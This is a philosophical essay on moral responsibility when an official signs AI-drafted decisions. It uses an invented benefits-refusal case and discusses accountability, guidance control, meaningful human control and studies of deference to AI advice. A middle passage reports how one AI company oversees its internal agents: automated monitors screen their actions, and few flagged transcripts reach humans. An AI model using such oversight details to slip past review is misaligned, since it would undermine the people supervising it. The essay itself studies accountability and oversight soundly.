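# Moral responsibility for decisions reasoned out partly by AI

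## What responsibility means, and when a decision is only partly the decider's

A person is morally responsible for something she did or failed to do when others can properly praise or blame her for it. Philosophers have mostly studied responsibility through cases in which one person thinks, chooses and acts. But a person who makes a decision with an AI system often asks it for a recommendation, gets one with reasons, and adopts both. If the decision is wrong and harms someone, how far is she responsible, and who else is?

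Ana, an invented example, is an officer in a public agency that pays sickness and disability benefits. She has 400 minutes a day to handle 80 files, or five minutes each. An AI system gathers the evidence for each claim, drafts the reasons and recommends paying or refusing. Ana then signs the decision. She is the decider because the agency decides in her name, however much or little of the reasoning she supplied. One of the refusals she signs is wrong. The claimant's medical records contain no entries for several months, and the system treated the gap as a sign of recovery. Such gaps can have other causes, such as a house move, a clinic closing or a patient being too ill to travel. The claimant had not recovered and now has no income because of the refusal.

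### Four things people mean by "responsible"

Ana is causally responsible for the refusal because her signature sent it out, but that doesn't settle whether she is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a survey of the field, gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. A small child can also cause a disaster and bear no blame. The clinic that kept patchy records, the engineers who built the system and the manager who set the quota helped to cause the refusal too.

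Role-based responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job. Ana was responsible for disability claims before she opened the file, and she would be even if she never made a mistake. People use the word in this sense when they say a country has a responsibility to help an ally, meaning that it ought to. Ana's duties are what she should do, but they do not settle whether she deserves blame when something goes wrong. She might do everything the job requires and still sign a wrong refusal, while a lazy colleague who skips the reading might, by luck, make no wrong decisions all year.

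Legal responsibility depends on whom a legal system will penalise or compel to pay. It overlaps with moral responsibility but often differs from it. The law can make an employer pay for an employee's error when the employer did nothing wrong, and plenty of shabby conduct is legal. A tribunal might order Ana's agency to pay the claimant for every missed month without deciding whether Ana was careless.

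The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, as a first approximation, that to judge someone morally responsible for what she did is to judge that she has certain powers and capacities and that her behaviour arose from them in the right way. This applies to praise as well as blame. If Ana had noticed the gap, telephoned the claimant and paid the claim, we could ask how much of the credit was hers. Philosophers write far more about blame, partly because blame tends to bring sanctions, so getting it right matters more.

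### Attributability, answerability, accountability

Even within moral responsibility, the word "responsibility" covers several relations. One distinction among them grew out of an argument between the philosophers Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. In a 1990 book, Wolf attacked theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their "real selves", that is, their own values. She thought these theories capture only a superficial kind of responsibility, because they leave out how people came by those values and whether they could have formed better ones. Watson replied that there are two kinds of responsibility here and that neither is superficial.

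One sense of responsibility is attributability. An action is attributable to a person when it expresses her own values or evaluation, and so reveals something about her. The other is accountability, in which other people make demands of her and may blame her, impose a sanction or require her to make amends if she fails to meet them. These responses can hurt her, so accountability raises a question of fairness that attributability does not.

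Wolf's own example shows that, in Watson's terms, an action can be attributable to someone whose accountability for it is in doubt. JoJo's father, a sadistic dictator, raises him to follow in his footsteps. As an adult, JoJo imprisons and tortures people, and he is content to be a man who does so. The cruelty is attributable to him because it reflects what he values. But his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with it, and Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible.

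David Shoemaker later added answerability. A person is answerable when others can properly ask her to explain and justify what was done. Philosophers use the term differently. Shoemaker ties it to a person's evaluative judgements, while Derk Pereboom, who rejects the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame, uses it for a kind of responsibility that a sceptic can accept. Answerability, too, can occur without blame. Suppose Ana takes over the work of a colleague who has fallen ill, and a claimant rings to ask why the agency turned him down last week. Ana is the right person to ask, and she can't just reply that someone else made the decision. She has to find the reasons and either defend them or put the decision right. But nobody should blame her for the refusal, because it doesn't express her judgement.

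Attributionists, among them T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, deny that these relations separate so neatly. They hold that attributability is enough for accountability. If an action reflects a person's judgement about how much others matter, those others may hold her to account for it, whatever formed her character. Critics reply that this makes blame too much like handing out a bad mark. In Ana's case, Watson's view leads directly to the question of whether it is fair to demand better of someone with five minutes a file. An attributionist can also consider the workload, but mainly as evidence, since a hurried signature from an overloaded officer is weaker evidence of her regard for claimants than the same signature from an idle one. Watson's framing seems more natural for office work, where so much of what people do badly reflects their working conditions.

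Accountability usually has two conditions. The control condition is that the person had the right kind of control over what was done, though theories differ on which kind that is. The knowledge condition is that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and why it mattered.

Either condition, control or knowledge, can fail without the other. An officer whose software sends refusals before she can stop them may know what is happening but have no control over it. If she has full power to pay or refuse but is working from forged records, she lacks knowledge instead. Both conditions also affect whether responsibility for an act extends to the harm it causes. Carolina Sartorio proposes that someone responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that the relevant knowledge conditions hold. So if Ana is responsible for signing, she is responsible for the claimant's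 lost income only if she foresaw, or could and should have foreseen, what a wrong refusal would do. This is easy to establish, since everyone in a benefits office knows what a refusal does. It is much harder to establish whether she should have known that this refusal was wrong.

### Borrowed reasoning, old and new

Deciders have always relied on other people for much of their reasoning. Ministers sign submissions that civil servants wrote, and surgeons operate based on radiologists' reports. Before Ana's agency bought its software, a medical assessor would have summarised the records for her and perhaps advised on the claim. People have still held ministers, surgeons and benefits officers responsible for their decisions, and it would be strange to stop merely because some of the reasoning now comes from a machine.

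The largest difference, though, is in who can answer for the error. If a human assessor had misread the gap, a manager could have asked her why. She might have had an excuse, such as the clinic having mislabelled the file, and others could still expect care from her. Philosophers who follow P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay on resentment shaped much of the modern debate, distinguish excuses from exemptions. An agent is exempt if nobody can reasonably demand better of them, as with a very young child. People usually treat AI software as exempt in this sense. A manager who discovers the error can reprimand Ana and have the software corrected, but would achieve nothing by reprimanding the software.

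This is awkward because the software can talk. Michael McKenna describes holding someone responsible as a conversation in stages: a person does something morally significant, others respond with blame, and she gives an account of herself, perhaps with an apology. Ana's system can generate both an account and an apology on request. Whether it understands the words is disputed. But it currently has no job to lose and no means of its own to compensate the claimant, and few people would regard its apology as a real one.

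The developer can answer for how it tested the software, and the agency for why it bought it, but probably neither can explain why an absence of records in this file counted as a recovery. Now that no assessor stands between the records and the officer, Ana may be the only person who can properly be called on to explain that step. If she doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility either, there may be a responsibility gap, in which someone seemingly ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions.

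A second difference is how much of the argument the adviser supplies. When a radiologist reports a shadow on the lung, the surgeon can see where the radiologist's part ends and still has to work out whether to operate. The draft on Ana's screen covers everything from the records to the refusal, including the reasons, so she can sign it without doing any of the reasoning herself. This is not wholly new, since clerks have long drafted whole judgments for judges. But a clerk has read the papers and can be sent back to them, so at least one person has usually thought the case through, whereas it may be that no person has thought through Ana's refusal.

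The software is also faster than a person. A human assessor who needs an hour to write a report can send Ana only a handful a day, and she can easily keep up. The software can fill her queue overnight, which makes her reading the slowest step in the process and the obvious one for a manager to shorten. The five minutes in Ana's case are invented, but we should expect the same pressure wherever drafting becomes much faster and checking does not.

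### How much work AI already leads

The most detailed recent figures come from the AI company Anthropic, which uses its own model, Claude, to help develop later versions, though figures from ordinary offices would be more useful here. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show outsiders how much of that work the AI performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least at the next level down, where the AI does large chunks under close direction.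 None of the areas measured had reached full autonomy.

The company was reporting on itself, so the number warrants some caution. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks.

The figures on supervision matter at least as much as the 26 per cent. According to Raj, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens each action before it happens. Further automated review flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person, whereas every file Ana handles at least appears on her screen.

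Newer evidence comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control of the process, and much of the speed-up came from their using AI as a research assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Readers can't check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders,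 agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

"Leads" and "research assistant" could easily both describe the same work, in which a person sets the task, the machine does most of it, and the person looks at the result and accepts it. Ana is in roughly the same position. An AI company is surely well ahead of most workplaces in working this way, so its figures are no guide to how benefits offices run today. But they do show that the arrangement exists on a large scale and, by the company's own count, went from marginal to common in about six months.

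### Three ways to sign the same refusal

How Ana came to sign matters a great deal, but the facts of her case don't establish it. Three versions of the case fit those facts, each with the same file, draft and mistake.

In the first case, Ana glances at the recommendation, sees nothing odd and signs without opening the medical records. If the claimant asked her why the agency refused, she could read out the reasons on the screen, but she would be learning them herself as she read.

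In the second case, she checks the draft against the records and sees the gap. She agrees with the system's reading of it, which seems plausible to her because people who get better do stop going to the doctor. The error is now hers as well as the system's, in the sense that she looked at the same evidence and drew the same wrong conclusion, although she had already seen the system's conclusion when she did so.

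In the third, something about the file bothers her, and she argues it through with the AI for an hour. She raises objections, the system answers them, she presses some and drops others, and the draft changes as they go. She adopts the result and could defend it at length without looking at the screen, but it is still wrong. The hour also leaves her 340 minutes for the other 79 files, or about four minutes and 18 seconds each. If she gave every file an hour, one day's queue would take her twelve working days.

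Ana's signature causes the refusal in all three versions. Her office and its duties are the same, and so, very probably, is the legal position of the claimant, who can appeal against a wrong refusal however the officer reached it. Only her moral responsibility seems likely to change. Most people would probably blame the Ana who glanced more readily than the Ana who spent an hour, with some reason, since the second plainly took trouble over the claimant. But the Ana who glanced can say that the agency gave her five minutes and told her to use the tool. The hour of argument is also less reassuring than it looks, because the system that misread the gap also answered the second Ana's objections, so a good part of what she would call her own reasoning may have come from the same source as the mistake.

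## Establishing who supplied which part of the reasoning

Ana would probably call the refusal her own work if she had argued for an hour, and might well call it the system's if she had only glanced, but she could be wrong in either case. We need to find out who did which part of the thinking before blaming or excusing anyone, because it is tempting to decide who is at fault and then remember the facts to match.

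### Six stages of a decision

A decision like Ana's has six stages: framing the question, choosing what evidence counts, working out the options, weighing them, reaching a conclusion and writing the justification. Real decisions don't follow this order neatly, and a person weighing the options may go back for more evidence. But it helps to list the stages because an AI system can take over some but not others.

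To fill in the stages for Ana, suppose the question under the agency's rules is whether the claimant is fit for work. The system narrows this to whether the records show continuing illness, and selects the documents it treats as relevant. The agency designed the screen, which has two buttons, one to pay and one to refuse.

| Stage | Ana glances | Ana checks the records | Ana argues for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
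| Framing the question | Agency, then system | Agency, then system | Agency, then system, unless Ana challenges it |
| Choosing what evidence counts | System | System; Ana reads what it selected | System; Ana queries some of it |
| Generating options | Agency | Agency | Agency, unless Ana thinks of another |
| Weighing them | System | System, then Ana | Ana and system in turn |
| Concluding | System recommends, Ana signs | System recommends, Ana agrees and signs | System recommends, Ana is won round and signs |
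| Writing the justification | System | System | System, redrafting after Ana's objections |

The table includes the agency even though no manager saw the file, because whoever put two buttons on the screen did a small part of the reasoning for every claim handled on it. Counting cells in the table doesn't give a party's share of responsibility, because some stages matter more than others. Formal measures of degrees of causal responsibility exist, but applying them requires knowing what depended on what as well as who did the work.

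### How the early stages can settle the result

Several months without an entry count against the claimant if the question is whether the records show continuing illness. If the question is whether they show recovery, the same months are no evidence of it, and Ana would presumably go on paying. So the wording of the question largely settles the decision before anyone weighs the evidence.

The choice of evidence can be just as decisive. Suppose the claimant had written to say that she was moving house and changing clinics, and the system had classed her letter as correspondence rather than medical evidence. In the version where Ana checks the draft against the records, she could read every page in front of her and still not learn about the move, because the system also selected those pages.

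The obvious response to an unexplained gap is to ring the clinic, but there is no button for that. An officer who is unsure still has to pick one of the two buttons, and one is already chosen in the draft.

What people see first also affects how they interpret the rest. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes how people rely too heavily on the first piece of information they receive (anchoring) and remember best what came first (primacy). The study was about AI summaries at the top of search results, but Ana's draft is in much the same position, because she reads the system's account of the claimant before anything by the claimant's doctor.

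A paper form also frames the question and limits the answers, so none of this is unique to AI. The person who decides last isn't bound by the early stages if she can reopen them and has time to do it. This matters most for the Ana who argued. If she spent the hour disputing how much weight the gap deserved, she was working within the question the system had set. She supplied much more of the reasoning if she challenged that framing by asking why a missing record should be evidence of anything, even though she lost the argument.

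### Weight of advice

Psychologists have a simple measure of how far someone moves towards advice. They record her judgement before and after she gets it, then divide the distance she moved by the distance she would have moved had she adopted the advice completely:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose Ana scores incapacity from 0 to 100 and gives this claimant 60. After seeing the AI's score of 20, she settles on 28. She has moved 32 of the 40 points between her first score and the AI's, so the weight is 0.8. It would be 0 if she had kept her own score and 1 if she had adopted the AI's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts with advice from a single AI source, and the average weight was 0.38.

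Even a modest weight on the advice can change the outcome. If the agency pays anyone who scores 50 or more, Ana's initial 60 would mean payment, but any weight above 0.25 would lead her to refuse. At a weight of 0.38, she would finish at about 45 and the claimant would lose her income. But if Ana had started at 40, she would have refused without the advice, and even a weight of 0.8 would not have changed the outcome.

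The measure also works poorly when the initial judgement is close to the advice. An officer who moves from 22 to the AI's 20 has a weight of 1, the same as one who moves from 90 to 20. If an officer starts at 20, the formula divides by zero.

A more serious problem is that in an office the AI usually answers before the person has formed a view. The Ana who glanced and the Ana who checked had no view of the claim before they saw the draft, so the formula has no initial judgement to use and the weight is undefined. For this reason, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment in which people labelled images, showed the AI's recommendation only after the participant's initial choice. When someone sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, an observer can't tell whether she followed it or would have chosen the same thing anyway. The Ana who argued did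 have a doubt, but she never turned it into a score, and the draft she was arguing with kept changing.

Even when we can calculate the weight of advice, it covers only the end of the process. If Ana reads the documents the system selected, scores the claimant at 25 because of them, and then keeps her score after seeing the system's 20, her weight of advice is 0. She looks independent, although the system's choice of documents shaped her score. The weight also doesn't show why she changed a score. She may have gone from 60 to 28 because the AI pointed out a test result she had missed, which is a legitimate use of advice, or because she was tired and on her seventy-ninth file of the day.

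### What she would have decided otherwise

The other test is counterfactual. What would Ana have decided without the AI, or if it had recommended the opposite?

These two comparisons can give different answers. The Ana who glanced would very likely have signed a recommendation to pay just as readily, so in that sense the recommendation determined the outcome. But if she had read the file without the AI, she might also have taken the gap for a recovery. The Ana who checked found that interpretation plausible, so she is perhaps even more likely to have reached it alone. The Ana who argued had doubts until the AI talked her out of them, and without it she might well have paid the claim or phoned the clinic. If so, the AI's presence changed the outcome only in the version where Ana did the most thinking.

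"Without the AI" is also vague. If the agency switched the software off, it would have to bring back its medical assessor or cut the quota of 80 files, and Ana's decision could depend on which it chose. Reversing the recommendation changes nothing else, so it is usually the cleaner comparison.

Nobody can repeat Ana's afternoon, so the evidence has to come from groups. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked 490 people about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the $200 already agreed or to a stranger online for $300. Participants answered on a 100-point scale and then used an AI adviser for a while. They next received advice randomly assigned to favour either the selfish or the generous option, and answered again. Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points.

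That average counts movement in either direction, and some people would have shifted a little without any advice, so the difference between the groups is more informative. Among people whose adviser had given sensible answers earlier in the session, the two opposite recommendations pushed judgements about 24 points further apart. This is good evidence that the recommendation mattered on average, but it doesn't show which participants would have reached the same judgement whichever recommendation they received. An agency would face the same limit if it gave Ana's file to 40 of her colleagues and gave half of them a draft recommending payment as well.

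The comparison should also include a third option besides paying and refusing. Ana could have answered "I don't know", and she would then have telephoned. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement than people without it, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain by being accurate. The AI may have changed what Ana did by stopping her from considering that answer.

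The counterfactual test is a good way to find what a result depended on, but even better data won't make it reliable for identifying who did the reasoning. If Ana would have made the same mistake unaided, the AI made no difference to the outcome, yet it still supplied the reasoning she signed. Similarly, a student who copies an answer she could have worked out herself has still copied it. To identify who did the reasoning, we have to go back to the stages.

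### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in all, using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

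In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory. Of these, 121 had no AI and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random, with a short explanation either way. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They accepted 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

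People without AI got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5 per cent right when it was set to give a wrong one. They were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8 per cent overstates the share of people who went wrong because of the AI, since the faulty answers were mistakes that people tend to make on their own. Participants got 54.2 per cent of the puzzles wrong without AI and 68.5 per cent wrong with a faulty chatbot available. If a faulty answer seldom helped anyone to the right one, the AI accounts for the extra 14.3 points, or about one in five of the wrong answers. The share is higher, perhaps one in three, if we leave out the puzzles on which nobody opened the chatbot. The effect is substantial,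 but most of the people who accepted a faulty answer would probably have been wrong anyway. The same may be true of an officer who already shares the system's assumption that people who stop seeing the doctor have got better.

The experiment doesn't show much about scrutiny either. Shaw and Nave count a participant as having surrendered if she consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count the same as someone who pasted in the answer. This measure would therefore class both the Ana who glanced and the Ana who checked as having surrendered.

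The later experiments changed the working conditions. Participants given 30 seconds per puzzle accepted faulty answers about as often as those with unlimited time (72.3 per cent against 74.6 per cent), but were worse at finding the right answer when they rejected the chatbot's. In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance at a $20 prize for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the faulty answers, against 20.0 per cent in the control group. So people can be much more critical, at least when they have an incentive and immediate feedback. Ana doesn't find out whether a refusal was wrong unless the claimant appeals, and by then she may have signed several thousand more.

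Shaw and Nave didn't record what participants thought before they opened the chatbot. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, compared people's first answers with their final ones. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Each participant gave an initial judgement, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The researchers set the AI to be right exactly half the time.

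On average, participants abandoned 0.995 correct first answers for a wrong recommendation and corrected 0.600 wrong ones with the AI's help, so the AI made them slightly less accurate. But they switched to its answer on only about 1.6 of the 12 cars. An AI that is right half the time should disagree with people on about six of the 12, so they switched in roughly a quarter of the disagreements. Just over half of the participants never gave up a correct answer.

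A quarter may be so much lower than 79.8 per cent partly because people who have committed themselves to an answer are reluctant to drop it. The two figures also measure different things. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants who agreed with the chatbot from the start count as accepting its answer, whereas on the car task only a change of mind counts. The participants with a chatbot also chose when to consult it, presumably when they were stuck. Guessing the price of a car is a different task from solving a puzzle, and neither is much like deciding whether a stranger keeps her income.

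There is also evidence that people can get advice without changing their decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reported on 572 people, most of whom had to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, and those who got advice stated a preference before the conversation. Neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. People may hold on more firmly to a choice about their own money and values than to an answer to a puzzle. Ana's task has elements of both, so her use of the tool is not enough to show that she surrendered.

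### Records, and why memory is a poor substitute

Experiments can help estimate how likely an officer in Ana's position was to rely on the AI, but only the records can establish what she did with this file. Four kinds of record are especially useful.

Ana's prompts are the best evidence of which ideas were hers. In the case where Ana argued, if she asked about the gap before the system mentioned it, she noticed the problem herself. The edits to the draft show who wrote which passage and whether any objection changed the reasoning or only the wording. An unedited draft is weak evidence that she read it carelessly, since a careful reader who agrees with a draft has no need to change it.

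A short review time can rule out a full reading, since nobody reads 30 pages of medical records in 20 seconds. With a log of which documents Ana opened, we could tell whether she checked or only glanced. Long times are harder to interpret because she may have been doing something else.

A single override, in which an officer rejects the AI's draft recommendation, reveals little about how well she reviews its work. Her overrides across many files reveal much more, but only if there is something to compare them with. If the system is wrong in one file out of a hundred, a perfect officer would override it only about 20 times in 2,000 files, so a low rate could mean that she reviews the drafts well or that she doesn't review them at all. A better measure is whether she rejects wrong drafts more often than right ones. The agency can test this by adding some drafts that it knows to be wrong and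 stopping them before they reach a claimant.

An even better record would be Ana's own judgement from before she saw the draft. Matschak and colleagues recommend that systems require users to form and record such a judgement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used a format that an office could copy, in which participants made a choice and rated their confidence in it, saw the advice, then confirmed or changed the choice. Ana could hardly do this for all 80 files with five minutes for each. But if the agency initially hid the draft on one file in ten, it would have eight measurements per officer per day.

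All of these records are about Ana. To find out who framed the question and picked the evidence, an investigator needs the agency's side of the log: which documents the system retrieved and which it left out, what instructions it ran on, and who approved the screen.

If nobody kept such records, the agency will have to ask Ana, and she may get it wrong without lying. Psychologists distinguish remembering an item from remembering its source. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember which things they created with AI and which without it. People usually recognise material more easily if they generated it themselves, but generating it can also make it harder to remember whose idea it was, particularly when their own material resembles someone else's. This is most worrying in the version of the case where Ana argued with the system, because after an hour of trading points with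 it on a single subject, she may sincerely remember some of its points as hers.

Asking people whether the AI influenced them doesn't seem to help much. In a further experiment by Landes and colleagues, with 663 people, the adviser recommended the selfish option and gave good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Participants who got no reasons moved about seven points towards the advice, and those who got absurd ones moved about seven points away from it. Yet the groups agreed about equally that they would have answered that way regardless. Their replies may have been accurate, since the shifts were about the same size and the statement they were rating didn't mention direction. But an investigator couldn't have told from the replies alone which group had moved towards the advice and which had moved away from it.

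By the time anyone asks Ana about the decision, she will also have read the reasons on the screen, probably more than once, and will know that the refusal was wrong. She could explain the decision fluently in any of the three versions. If the agency has kept only her signature and the final letter, it may be unable to tell which version is true.

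## Judging whether the person controlled the decision

Suppose the agency did keep full records, and they show that the system did most of the reasoning behind the refusal. Ana may still have controlled the decision, just as a minister can control a decision that her civil servants reasoned out. So we need an account of control that doesn't assume that whoever did the reasoning controlled the decision.

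### Guidance control

The obvious test is whether Ana could have done otherwise. She could have, by pressing a button to pay the claim. Philosophers call this power to choose among alternatives regulative control, and many have thought that responsibility requires it. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a counterexample, and philosophers now call examples like it Frankfurt cases. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is about to play the banjo. Jerry Garcia, here a demon, wants him to play and will manipulate him if he shows any sign of choosing not to. Zappa shows no such sign and plays because he wants to, so Garcia does nothing. Zappa couldn't have avoided playing, but he seems just as responsible for it as if Garcia had been absent.

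Critics ask how Garcia could know what Zappa was about to do. If some earlier sign guarantees the choice, the choice was already determined, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Zappa is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the choice, Zappa might still have chosen differently after giving it. Philosophers still disagree about this, but it matters less for Ana, since nobody would excuse her on the grounds that the laws of physics determined that she would sign.

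In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use cases like Zappa's to build a theory of control. They argue that responsibility requires only guidance control, which depends on the process, or "mechanism", that actually led to the action. The chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* starts with a rough version of the theory, in which this mechanism must be the agent's own and weakly responsive to reasons. In the finished theory, it must be moderately responsive.

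To apply the test, we keep the process that actually ran, change the reasons, and see whether the process would lead to a different action. Suppose Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked Zappa to play the guitar instead. With Garcia there, Zappa would have gone on playing the banjo. But Garcia did nothing, so he wasn't part of the process that led Zappa to play, and we leave him out of the test. Without him, Zappa would have picked up the guitar. Zappa's banjo playing therefore came from a process that responds to reasons, even though he had no alternative.

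Responsiveness combines receptivity, which is recognising reasons, with reactivity, which is acting on them. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) summarises the theory as requiring a process that leads the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. The threshold for reactivity is low because people often see what they ought to do and fail to do it, and we don't usually excuse them for that. Receptivity also has to follow an intelligible pattern, so an officer who noticed hospital letters only on Tuesdays would not be receptive enough, even if she recognised many reasons.

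Alfred Mele thinks the threshold for reactivity is too low. He describes an agoraphobic man who would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man would act on that reason, yet it seems wrong to say that he controls his staying indoors on an ordinary day. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* likewise argues that responsibility requires much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza ask for.

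The process must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza think she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. She has to see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world, and accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for how she chooses. She must also base this view of herself on suitable evidence, such as how people have responded to what she does. Most people come to see themselves this way as children, when their parents start to treat them as answerable. People take responsibility for kinds of process, such as ordinary deliberation, so they don't have to do it again for each decision.

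This makes control partly a matter of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares such properties to being a sunburn, since a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. If a neuroscientist secretly wired Ana to refuse claims through a process that responded very well to reasons, the refusals wouldn't be under her guidance control, because she never took responsibility for that process. Frankfurt disagreed, holding that a person is responsible for what she does with her character even if someone else installed it. Derk Pereboom and Mele raise the opposite challenge, asking how such manipulation differs from any other unchosen history that settles what a person will do.

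### Which process led to the refusal?

In Ana's case it is unclear which process to test. If we test Ana's deliberation, the process is hers, but how well it responds to reasons varies between the three versions of the case. We can see this if we imagine changing the file and ask what she would notice.

| Change to the file | Ana glances | Ana checks the records | Ana argues for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
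| The draft names the wrong claimant | Notices | Notices | Notices |
| The selected records include a hospital letter that the draft ignores | Misses it | Notices | Probably notices |
| A letter about moving house is filed as correspondence | Misses it | Misses it | Notices only if she asks for it |

If Ana only glanced at the draft, she could have caught little except obvious blunders, so she had very little guidance control when she signed it. She may still be responsible for choosing only to glance. This would be derivative responsibility, which comes from an earlier choice, and it depends on whether she had time to do more.

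The Ana who checked would have responded to a wide range of evidence, but she would have missed the letter that mattered most. Some critics think Fischer and Ravizza's theory goes wrong in cases like this. The theory requires only that the process recognise reasons in many circumstances, so a person can have guidance control over an action even if she couldn't have recognised the particular reason against it. If the theory is right, the Ana who checked meets the control condition, and any excuse has to come from the knowledge condition. That result is perhaps tolerable, provided somebody also asks what she could have known.

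The Ana who argued would have raised a good objection if she had thought of one, but its effect on the decision depended on the system. If the system generates a persuasive answer to every objection, good or bad, an hour of arguing makes the decision hardly more responsive than a glance would. A system that accepts every objection is no better, because the result depends on how persistent she is. Her objections give her control only if good ones change the draft more often than bad ones.

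Now suppose the process is Ana plus the system. This process is more responsive because the system goes through every document in the file. If the records had included a recent hospital admission, the system would presumably have drafted a payment, and Ana would have signed that too. But in the version where she glanced, nearly all of this responsiveness lies in software that she didn't choose and can't inspect. So Ana's own process did very little, and adding the system gives a process that did a lot but is mostly not hers.

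One could argue that Ana made the whole process her own by taking responsibility for it. People own their deliberation without understanding how their brains weigh evidence, so not understanding the software can't by itself rule out ownership. Ana knows that she decides with the system's help, and she may accept that others can blame her for the results. However, Fischer and Ravizza require that she accept this because of suitable evidence. If acceptance alone were enough, an agency could give its officers control by making them sign a form. Ana has little such evidence. She rarely learns which refusals were wrong, and if the supplier replaces the model, she may be using a different kind of process without knowing it.

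It seems better to treat the draft as evidence that enters Ana's own process, much as an expert's testimony enters a juror's. A juror can control her verdict without being able to repeat the expert's analysis. Her control depends on how she handles the testimony, and in particular on whether she would have rejected it if it had been bad. The corresponding test for Ana is whether her decision to sign depends on the quality of the drafts, which the agency could check by planting errors. A weakness of this comparison is that the juror also hears cross-examination and other witnesses, whereas the system chose most of what Ana could use to check its draft. She may therefore have real control over how she reads the records but almost no say in which ones she sees.

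Carolina Sartorio's version of the theory doesn't rely on a separate mechanism. She looks at everything that actually caused the action, including absences. Ana, for example, signed partly because no hospital letter turned up. But when she only glanced at the draft, the missing letter affected her signature solely through the draft, so we still have to decide whether the system's sensitivity to reasons counts as hers. It might if the system were literally part of her thinking, as the thesis of extended cognition allows, but that thesis needs its own argument.

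### Meaningful human control

Ana's limited control doesn't account for much of the decision, including how the question was framed and which evidence was chosen. We could instead apply the standard of meaningful human control, which means asking whether anyone controlled the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules. The standard came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people doubted that putting a person "in the loop" was enough. As Veluwenkamp explains, someone with too little information to assess a recommendation can't tell when to intervene.

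In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted guidance control to such arrangements. They replaced reasons-responsiveness with a tracking condition and ownership with a tracing condition. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate her own responsibility for what it does. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that she must have suitable training and the system must let her act on her responsibility, so naming someone isn't enough.

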